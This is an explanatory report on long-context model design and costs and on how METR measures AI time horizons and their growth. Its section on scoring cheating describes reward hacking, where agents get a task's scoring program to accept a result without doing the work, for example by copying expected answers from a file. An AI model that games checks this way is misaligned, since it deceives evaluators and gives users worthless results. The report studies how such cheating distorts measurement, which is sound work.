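DeepSeek-V4, from 2026, merges neighbouring tokens before storing them. Some layers merge every four tokens into one cache entry and use sparse attention to select among the entries. Others merge every 128 tokens, or nearly 100 words, into one entry and attend to all the entries, only about 7,800 for a million tokens. Every layer also has a sliding window that keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

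According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version of the model uses 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 uses at one million tokens. Its cache is about 2% of the size that a common design with eight key-value heads would need. Retrieval is stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse beyond that. Compression may be part of the reason, but models from other companies also get worse at these lengths.

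DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, shrinks the cache further by sharing one cache among several layers and storing the main entries at about four bits per number. Each token takes 890 bytes of cache, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. The computation needed to generate a token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to one million tokens.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 1 million tokens |
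|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B if no heads shared keys and values | 2.6 MB | 2,600 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 328 KB | 328 GB |
| Kimi K3 (partly assumed) | 25 KB | 26 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.6 KB | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 KB | 0.9 GB |

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache. The new model also has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't show that the compression is harmless. DeepSeek also reports that storing the cache at four bits caused a marginal loss.

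Reading a long input is still expensive. DeepSeek changed the design of V4.1-Flash mainly for agents, which read far more than they write. The upper 20 of its 40 layers take the keys and values for older text from the output of layer 20, so most of the input has to pass through only the lower half of the network. This cuts the computation needed to read the input nearly in half, but DeepSeek still names reading, storage and data transfer as the main obstacles to lower prices.

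### Training for long inputs

A model also has to learn to use a long context. Attention by itself ignores word order, so most models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer multiplies a query by a key, the rotations affect the score only through the difference between their angles, which depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

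The pairs rotate at different speeds. Pair i turns by b^(−2i/d) radians per token, where b is a constant called the base and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. With the original base of 10,000 and a head dimension of 128, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn. Training on texts of 4,000 tokens covers only the first 7% of that turn. An input of 100,000 tokens then produces angles that never occurred in training, and the model's attention scores become unreliable.

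Developers solve this by slowing the rotation. Meta raised the base to 500,000 for Llama 3, so the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to make a full turn. That pair now reaches at 188,000 tokens the angle it used to reach at 4,000. Another method divides all positions by a constant, so that a long text fits within the range the model was trained on. Both methods make neighbouring positions harder to tell apart, so the model usually needs more training on long texts. LongRoPE, which *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) cites, adapts the second method to windows of more than two million tokens. Position encoding is therefore unlikely to be what keeps windows near one million.

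The extra training for long contexts is expensive, so developers leave it until late in the process. DeepSeek-V4's training started with sequences of 4,000 tokens and moved up to 16,000, 64,000 and finally one million.

Suitable training texts are also hard to find. A million tokens is about seven novels, and very few documents are that long. DeepSeek says it gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports when it collected long documents, but a typical paper has only 10,000 or 20,000 tokens. Joining short documents fills the sequence without teaching the model to connect distant passages. Meta found that preventing Llama 3 from attending from one joined document to another made little difference in ordinary training but was important in training on very long sequences.

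Even a real long document doesn't necessarily teach a model to use distant text. A model can usually predict the next word of a novel from the last few pages, so it gets little practice at using information from 500,000 tokens earlier. Large code collections are better, because a function may depend on a definition in a distant file. Records of long agent runs may be better still, since a late step often depends on an early result and developers can produce as many records as they can pay for. DeepSeek already trains on agent data, and it has built its system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, to handle sequences of a million tokens. The shortage of suitable training data may therefore ease as agents get better at long tasks.

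### What long inputs cost

Developers charge for input and output by the token, and several charge a higher rate when the input is long. Willison has recorded these prices since 2024.

| Date | Model | Price per million input tokens | Price for longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $3.50 | $7.00 above 128,000 tokens |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 | $2.50 above 200,000 tokens |
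| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | $3.00 | $6.00 above 200,000 tokens |

In March 2026, Anthropic dropped its long-context surcharge for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so a token cost the same anywhere in the million-token window. At that time, Google still charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 above 272,000.

These surcharges are small compared with the extra computation that ordinary attention needs for long inputs. With a design like Llama 3.1 70B's, reading a million tokens takes about ten times as much computation per token as reading a short text, but no surcharge in the table more than doubles the price. The companies may be using designs that need less computation, or they may be spreading the cost over many customers who send short inputs.

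Cached inputs matter more for agents, which resend the whole record at every step. In the shop repair, the scaffold calls the model about eight times and sends roughly 300,000 tokens in total, although the record never grows much beyond 60,000. If the provider keeps the KV cache between calls, the model reads only the new part each time. DeepSeek stores these caches on disk.

Google introduced a discount for cached input in May 2024. It halved the price of the repeated part of a prompt, but Google charged $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens. Sending the same million tokens 100 times in an hour would have cost $700 without the cache and about $355 with it. For a single request, the storage fee would have been more than the saving. Anthropic introduced its own version that August.

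### Why context windows stopped near one million tokens

Memory was probably the main limit on context length in 2023 and 2024, when one user's million-token context could have filled most of a server's memory. It is much less of a constraint now. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could store ten million tokens in 8.9 GB, about the memory Llama 3.1 70B needs for 27,000 tokens, yet its window is one million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their designs, so their caches may be much larger, though Google was already selling a two-million-token window in 2024.

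Computation is a better explanation, because the amount needed to read an input still grows faster than the input's length. Even in V4.1-Flash, some layers score the whole context for every token, so ten times as much input requires a hundred times as many scores. Still, a company could charge the few customers who want longer windows for the extra computation. Linear attention also makes longer windows possible, and the Chinese developer MiniMax has used it to support up to four million tokens.

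A shortage of training data would explain why longer windows have so far been of little use. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on sequences of a million tokens, but its retrieval still gets worse beyond 128,000. Llama 4 Scout could reliably use only a tiny part of its ten-million-token window.

Demand for very long contexts also seems to be low. When DeepSeek tested V4 on coding tasks, it limited the context to 512,000 tokens, half the model's maximum. In a web research test, it cleared the context during the run instead of letting it grow. OpenAI cut its window by more than half with GPT-5, which it probably would not have done if many customers had been filling the larger window.

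Low demand for long inputs and models' poor use of them probably best explain the halt. Customers have little reason to pay for ten million tokens if the model fails to use much of what they contain. Training might fix this, but developers have little reason to pay for it if an agent can work from a summary. The cost of reading long inputs strengthens both effects, while memory is now the least important of the four factors.

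## How is a time horizon measured, and how far can the number be trusted?

METR has to estimate a model's time horizon, whereas a company sets its model's context window and can publish the number. The estimate depends on which tasks METR chooses, how long people take to complete them, how METR runs the agent, and what curve it fits to the results.

### Tasks and human times

METR draws its tasks from three collections. SWAA has very short software tasks, HCAST has longer ones, and RE-Bench has a few long problems in machine-learning research. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories.

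Many of the tasks are similar to one another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 79 families of related tasks among the 228 tasks in TH1.1, the set METR introduced in January 2026. An agent that solves one task in a family will often solve the others, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

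To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays contractors to attempt it, usually about four times per task. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The human task time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours and a fourth fails, METR leaves out the failed attempt and takes the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. The ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic scale and is less affected by one very slow person.

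METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, in some cases because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, it used an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking that the task worked.

The method makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that human completion time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. Human time can be a poor guide in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to repeat the analysis on questions about videos, where human time and model success were only weakly correlated.

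### Running the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small practice set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes problems unrelated to the model's ability, such as a badly formatted tool call. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, with a limit on tokens and time, for a total of over a thousand runs. In theory the runs take about a day, but METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because servers break down and tasks need repairs.

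After the runs, METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The six runs provide less information than six independent runs would, because an agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right probabilities, all of an agent's attempts at a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases. In the data, they do in 83%. More runs of the same tasks would therefore improve the estimate only slightly, while more tasks would improve it a lot.

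### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a set of successes and failures for every task. It fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. β sets how steeply the curve falls. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β).

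An agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are enough to calculate its β. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives four hours and 49 minutes at 50% for that model and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.41. Suppose that Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of 12 hours, had the same slope. Its predicted success rates would be:

| Human task time | Chance of success |
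|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 31% |

For the one-hour task, log₂ 12 is 3.58, and 0.41 × 3.58 is 1.47, so p is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.47)), or 81%. The 80% time horizon is the task time at which the exponent term equals ln 4:

t₈₀ = h / 2^(ln 4 / β)

With β = 0.41, the divisor is 10.4, so a 50% time horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. To be 80% reliable on a task, an agent with this slope needs a 50% time horizon about ten times as long as the task.

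The 80% time horizon adds less information than it appears to, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, and can't fit the results on short and long tasks separately. Suppose a new model does exactly as well as the old one on short tasks and better on very long ones. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter and may cross 80% at a shorter task time than before, even though the model did no worse on any task. METR acknowledges this and says a more flexible curve would be better. It kept the simple one partly to make the method easy to understand, and it had added the 80% time horizon more or less as an afterthought. The curve's inflexibility may partly explain why Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon of 27 minutes was no better than that of older models.

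METR calculates a confidence interval by resampling its own data. It draws task families at random, with some appearing twice and others not at all, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the interval is the range that contains 95% of the results. The human time for each task stays the same, so the interval doesn't include any error in those times. The method also assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape.

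### How the estimates changed with a new set of tasks

METR's original set, TH1, had 170 tasks. For the updated set, TH1.1, it added 73, removed 15 and changed 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for six of the original 14 but only five of the 31, so the times for the longest tasks depend more on estimates in TH1.1 than in TH1.

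METR estimated the time horizons of 14 models again. The table has some of the results in minutes, with the confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
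| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Most of the new values lie within the old intervals, but the value for the later GPT-4 version falls just below its old interval. The models did not change. GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than an hour because METR gave it a different set of tasks, even though the two sets share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Because the weaker models' values fell and the stronger models' values rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

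METR also switched its software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while o3's was 94 in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. These differences are well within the intervals, and METR attributes only a small share of the overall change to the software. Still, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them, so a time horizon depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

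The longer tasks in TH1.1 narrowed the intervals for the best models, but not for long. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its time horizon with TH1 to 2.3 times with TH1.1.

### When models solve the longest tasks

To find where an agent's success curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1. The interval for its time horizon runs from five to 66 hours, Lee reports, and METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that METR is serious when it calls the measurement extremely noisy.

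A few tasks can change such an estimate substantially. Suppose the 31 longest tasks were all the same length and were the only evidence. A model that solved 17 of them would have a success rate of 55%, and one that solved 20 would have 65%. With β at 0.41, those three extra tasks would double the time horizon. If the human times for the tasks are guesses, the lengths at which the two models are compared are guesses too. The real fit also uses the shorter tasks, which makes it somewhat more stable.

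In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour value for Opus 4.6 literally. She notes that the benchmark has few very long tasks, that the human times for those tasks are guesses, and that the benchmark is nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 task set. A 20-hour result on that set is good evidence that a model can handle tasks of several hours, but very little evidence that it is twice as capable as a model with a 10-hour result.

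### TH2 and MCI

In November 2026, METR responded with TH2, a task set that includes much longer tasks. Timing skilled people on such tasks is very expensive. Four attempts at a 160-hour task take 640 hours of work, and four attempts at each of 30 such tasks would take 19,200 hours, or nearly ten working years. Newsroom America describes the human completion times for the added tasks as estimates.

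An expert can estimate how long a large task would take by breaking it into parts and estimating each one. It is easy to overlook time spent planning, waiting and correcting mistakes, and programmers are well known for underestimating their own projects. METR can compare estimates with measured times on shorter tasks, but the errors may be larger on tasks that take weeks than on tasks that take hours.

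The time a task takes a person can also be estimated from the models' results. If the models solve a new task about as often as they solve known ten-hour tasks, it is about as difficult for them as a ten-hour task. But this estimate can't serve as an independent measure of the same results. A task that takes a person 50 hours but is easy for AI would be recorded as a short task, so solving it wouldn't count as solving a long one.

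The November update also has more open-ended work, including tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. No program can score this kind of work reliably, so the results depend on the scorers as well as the models.

Besides the time horizon, Kinniment and colleagues use an index called MCI, which has its own statistical model. An index can be useful where human times are uncertain or missing. Psychologists have long used item-response theory to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. A question that even the best students get wrong is rated as hard, and a student who answers such questions correctly is rated as strong. The same calculation works for tasks and AI models. Epoch AI uses this idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's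 results on many benchmarks into a single score.

Nguyen and Fithian calculated ability scores of this kind from METR's data. After they stretched and shifted the scale to match METR's, the scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.996. The order of the models and the distances between them on METR's chart therefore don't depend much on how difficulty is converted into hours. The disadvantage of an index is that its points have no meaning outside the scale, whereas an employer can picture an eight-hour task.

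### How much the choice of curve matters

A mistake in METR's curve fitting affected its published values until March 2026. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that its program had applied regularization, a penalty that statisticians often use to avoid extreme results when they have little data. The program therefore did not find the curve that best fitted the data. Such penalties usually make a curve flatter. If a model solves most of the tasks in the set, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it, and the estimated time horizon is too long. The correction on 3 March lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. The TH1.1 values in the table of re-estimated models are from before the correction.

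A 20% error is small compared with an interval of five to 66 hours, but it shifted the latest models' measured time horizons in the same direction, and those models most affect estimates of recent growth.

METR normally fits a separate slope for each model. The same note tries a single slope for all of them. To compare the two approaches, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, hid one group at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and checked how well they predicted the hidden results. The single slope made better predictions on 11 of their 12 measures. With a single slope, the 80% time horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so it adds no information about a particular model.

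Nguyen and Fithian then dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The curve could rise or stay level but never fall, and all 26 models shared it. METR had tried splines before without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model and had too little data for each.

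The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes three. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's chart.

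The flat stretch may also explain why the time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell so much in the move to TH1.1. Both horizons were in or near the range of two to 30 minutes. If the success rate hardly changes across that range, the fitted curve could cross 50% almost anywhere in it, and changing a few tasks can move the crossing a long way.

For models with time horizons of two to 15 minutes, the spline changes the estimate substantially and sometimes moves it outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest models, all the curves nearly coincide, so the values for current models mostly stay the same, but the finding should change how people read the chart for 2023 and 2024. The improvement in predictions is clear only when the results of all the models are combined, because most individual models have too little data to show a difference.

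The tasks in TH1.1 go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the straight line need not continue beyond that. If difficulty levelled off between, say, 50 and 200 hours, time horizons would rise quickly through that range without much improvement in the models. If difficulty rose steeply there, time horizons would grow more slowly. TH2 extends the scale into this range, where only new data can show how difficulty changes.

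Other reanalyses similarly find that the doubling time is more reliable than individual time horizons. One, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, found that different analysis choices changed the doubling time by less than 10% but could shift individual time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Both can be true because if another method makes every time horizon 2.3 times longer, the whole line on the logarithmic chart moves up, but its slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same.

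In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 data with a form of item-response theory. All four described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. He also argues that METR's 80% time horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, a much bigger correction than anyone has proposed for the 50% values. It makes sense that the 80% values are less secure, because the data fix the middle of the curve relating success rate to task length, while the 80% point also depends on the curve's slope and shape.

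### How METR scores cheating

Agents sometimes get a task's scoring program to accept a result without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to write a fast sorting program might find the file with the expected answers and copy them. METR checks the records of the runs for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual review. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

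METR can count a run in which the agent cheats as a failure, leave it out or accept it as a success. Suppose an agent attempts ten-hour tasks and, in every ten runs, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 57% if it leaves them out and 70% if it accepts them. If these runs were the only evidence and the fitted curve had a slope β of 0.41, the time horizon would be about five hours, 16 hours or 42 hours.

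The differences were even larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are left out, and over 270 hours if cheating is accepted. The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest, an increase that would take more than a year and a half at a doubling time of 131 days. METR does not consider these figures robust. Two of them are also far above 16 hours, the point at which METR stops trusting TH1.1, so the size of the gap partly reflects a shortage of long tasks.

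The lowest of the three values, which counts cheating runs as failures, is the most useful to someone who wants the work done, because a copied answer is worthless to them. It may understate the model's ability, though, since an agent that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Leaving out the cheating runs probably gives too high a value, because an agent has more reason to cheat on a task it can't solve, so removing those runs also removes many likely failures. The highest value, which counts cheating runs as successes, mixes the ability to write software with the ability to fool a scoring program.

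### Whom METR timed

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which the AI publication Transformer printed in edited form, is the best-known criticism of how METR measured human completion times. Witkin calls the tasks contrived and accuses METR of relying on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, its chart would misstate how long the tasks take an ordinary programmer.

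METR reports that most of its contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and that those who did software tasks had more experience than those who did machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. METR chose skilled professionals on purpose, because it wants to know how long an expert who is new to the project would take. This clarifies which population the hours describe, but it only partly answers the charge of bias, because a few contractors can still be a poor sample of that population.

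With about four attempts per task, the estimate of how long a single task takes people can have a large error. If people's times typically differ from the average by a factor of two, the mean of four successful attempts will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.4. These errors are random, so they mostly cancel out over a hundred or more tasks. A bias that all the timings share does not cancel out however many tasks there are, so Witkin's complaint about who is in the sample is more serious than his complaint about its size.

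The effect of this bias depends on whether it changes with task length. If METR's people always need twice as long as a typical professional, every time horizon is twice what it should be, so 12 hours is really six, but the doubling time is correct. If the bias grows with task length, the doubling time is wrong too. Suppose the true time is c × t^γ, where t is METR's time and c and γ are constants. A doubling time of d months on METR's scale is then d/γ months on the true scale, so with γ = 0.8, four months would become five.

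METR's times for long tasks could be too long or too short. Newcomers may lose more time on a long task because they have more of the project to learn, which would make the times too long. Counting only successful attempts has the opposite effect, because people are more likely to fail or give up on a long task, and those who do are probably the slower ones.

METR's time horizon is the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, but the human contractors sometimes fail too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, uses METR's data to fit a success curve for people as well, and defines the time horizon as the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than people. By this measure, time horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period. Comparing models with people is sensible, but the result is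 fragile because the two curves fall in a similar way, so a small change in either moves the point where they cross by a lot. Also, a contractor who gave up on a test task might not have given up on it at work.

In TH1.1, the lengths of 26 of the 31 longest tasks are estimates, not times measured from people doing the tasks. If the estimators all tended to guess too high or too low, the error would affect the newest models' results most. METR could test for this by timing people on a random selection of the long tasks. Two successful attempts at each of ten 40-hour tasks would be enough to show whether the estimates are wrong by a factor of two on average, and would take about 800 hours of work.

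## How fast have time horizons grown?

The longest time horizon METR had measured grew about 200-fold in just under three years, from three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The pace is less certain. METR alone has published doubling times from about three to seven months, depending on the tasks and the starting year of the calculation.

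### The measured series

The models in the table had time horizons at or near the record when they came out. The date for Claude Mythos Preview is when METR added it to its chart.

| Date | Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds | – | TH1 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | TH1.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes | TH1.1 |
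| December 2024 | o1 | about 40 minutes | – | TH1.1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | TH1.1 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | TH1.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | TH1.1 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | TH1.1 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | TH1.1, corrected |
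| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | – | TH1.1, corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – | TH2 |

The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 are the easiest to compare, because METR published nearly all of them together in January 2026. Lee gives the values for GPT-3.5, o1 and Opus 4.6. The GPT-3.5 value comes from the older tasks, because METR would have had to change its scaffold substantially to run that model again.

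The value for Opus 4.6 includes METR's March 2026 correction, but the value for Opus 4.5 does not. If the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 value by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a factor of 2.8 instead of the 2.25 in the table.

The value for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound at the limit of what TH1.1 can measure. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeats METR's warning about noise. The table omits GPT-5.6 Sol because its value depends heavily on how METR scores cheating.

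*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Astra's time horizon is 3.3 times that of Opus 4.6, but the two values come from different tasks. The change in tasks alone could explain part of the difference, just as the new tasks in TH1.1 raised GPT-5's time horizon.

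METR also doesn't measure every model. In 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models whose time horizons it had not measured, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A model it skipped may have reached a given time horizon earlier than the table suggests.

### Why the doubling times differ

METR calculates a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of time horizons, using only models that were state of the art when they came out. In its first paper, from March 2025, METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR repeated the calculation for three periods with both task sets. The table shows the intervals where METR gives them.

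| Models released since | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With a doubling time of 196 days, time horizons grow 3.6x a year. With 131 days they grow 6.9x, and with 89 days 17x.

Growth since 2023 is faster with TH1.1 mainly because the models' time horizon estimates changed, but the selection of models changed too. METR calculated the trend from 17 state-of-the-art models with TH1 and 11 with TH1.1, partly because some older models are no longer available. The estimated growth rate since 2019 is the same with both versions because METR had to use the TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations. Lower estimates in the middle of the series and higher ones at the end mostly curve the trend line rather than change its overall slope, and METR notes that a straight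 line now fits slightly less well.

The 34-day drop in doubling time, to 131 days, probably reflects the new mix of task difficulty in TH1.1. Because TH1.1 kept most of the TH1 tasks, the drop is larger than one would expect from chance. The new estimate does lie inside the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks.

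The start date matters even more than the task set. Calculating the growth between pairs of models, with the time horizons from the first table, shows why:

| From | To | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7x | 4.3 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.4x | 27 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 12x | 2.6 months |
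| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6x | 2.9 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.4x | 3.4 months |

Time horizons hardly grew for 14 months after GPT-4. Trends that start in 2024 leave out most of this pause, so they show faster growth than trends that start in 2023. The doubling time up to Opus 4.5 is 151 days measured from the first GPT-4, 116 days from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and 93 days from GPT-4o. A figure of 89 days for the current doubling time therefore reflects the recovery from the pause as well as the growth that followed.

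For METR's November 2026 update, Faisal, again citing The Information, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (110 days), or growth of 10x a year. The figure comes without a start date or an interval, and both are needed to interpret it. Growth has been faster than the 131-day doubling time METR found in January if the figure covers models since 2023, but slower than the 89-day doubling time if it covers only models since 2024. The figure is consistent with the reported time horizon of 40 hours, since going from GPT-5's 214 minutes to 40 hours in 13 months takes a doubling time of 3.7 months, although that calculation mixes two task sets.

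Press reports also confuse the older figures. Newsroom America reported that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the March 2025 paper gave seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 result for models since 2023.

### Did growth speed up in 2024?

Several analyses find that growth sped up around 2024, but they disagree about how much. Epoch AI estimates that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so growth in 2025 was around 50% faster than the historical rate. He had thought a much larger jump was possible, to a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR introduced TH1.1, claims that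 time horizons grew about 3x a year before 2024 and have grown 10x a year since, which makes the trend line 2.1 times as steep on a logarithmic scale.

Results on other tests also suggest a speed-up. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The index uses a much broader set of tests than METR does, so a peculiarity of METR's tasks can't explain both results.

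Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and with the growing use of reinforcement learning to train them. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can for code and mathematics, and most of METR's tasks are of that kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had held the record on Epoch's index with 130 points since June 2024, until o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6 that September. The record has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning.

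The timing fits only roughly, because Epoch's break in April 2024 comes five months before the first reasoning models. Progress also sped up among models without reasoning. By Epoch's figures, the best of them gained only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then ten points in the 11 months to GPT-4.5. Reasoning probably explains a good part of the faster growth, but something else must also have been improving models.

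*METR Time Horizons* expected the faster pace to be temporary. When developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, it took up little of their computing budget, so they could increase it much faster than the budget grew. Once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as total spending. The post expected this limit to slow growth in 2026 or 2027. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows that growth had not slowed back to a doubling every seven months by November 2026.

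Time horizons have grown far faster since 2024 than in the year after GPT-4, but not much faster than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scale may also exaggerate the recent growth. In 2024 the best models' time horizon rose from five minutes (GPT-4o) to 40 (o1), mostly through the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. A modest improvement could have produced much of that eightfold increase.

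The growth after that is harder to explain away. Time horizons doubled every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, both of which lie above the flat part of the scale. If Opus 4.5's time horizon were 170 minutes, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be 182 days, close to the old trend. In *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a commenter makes a similar point about METR's earlier estimate for Opus 4.5. A value at about the 15th to 20th percentile of that estimate's interval gives a doubling time of five to six months measured from Claude Opus 4 and six to seven months measured from o3, compared with 3.5 and 4.5 months using METR's central estimates at the time.

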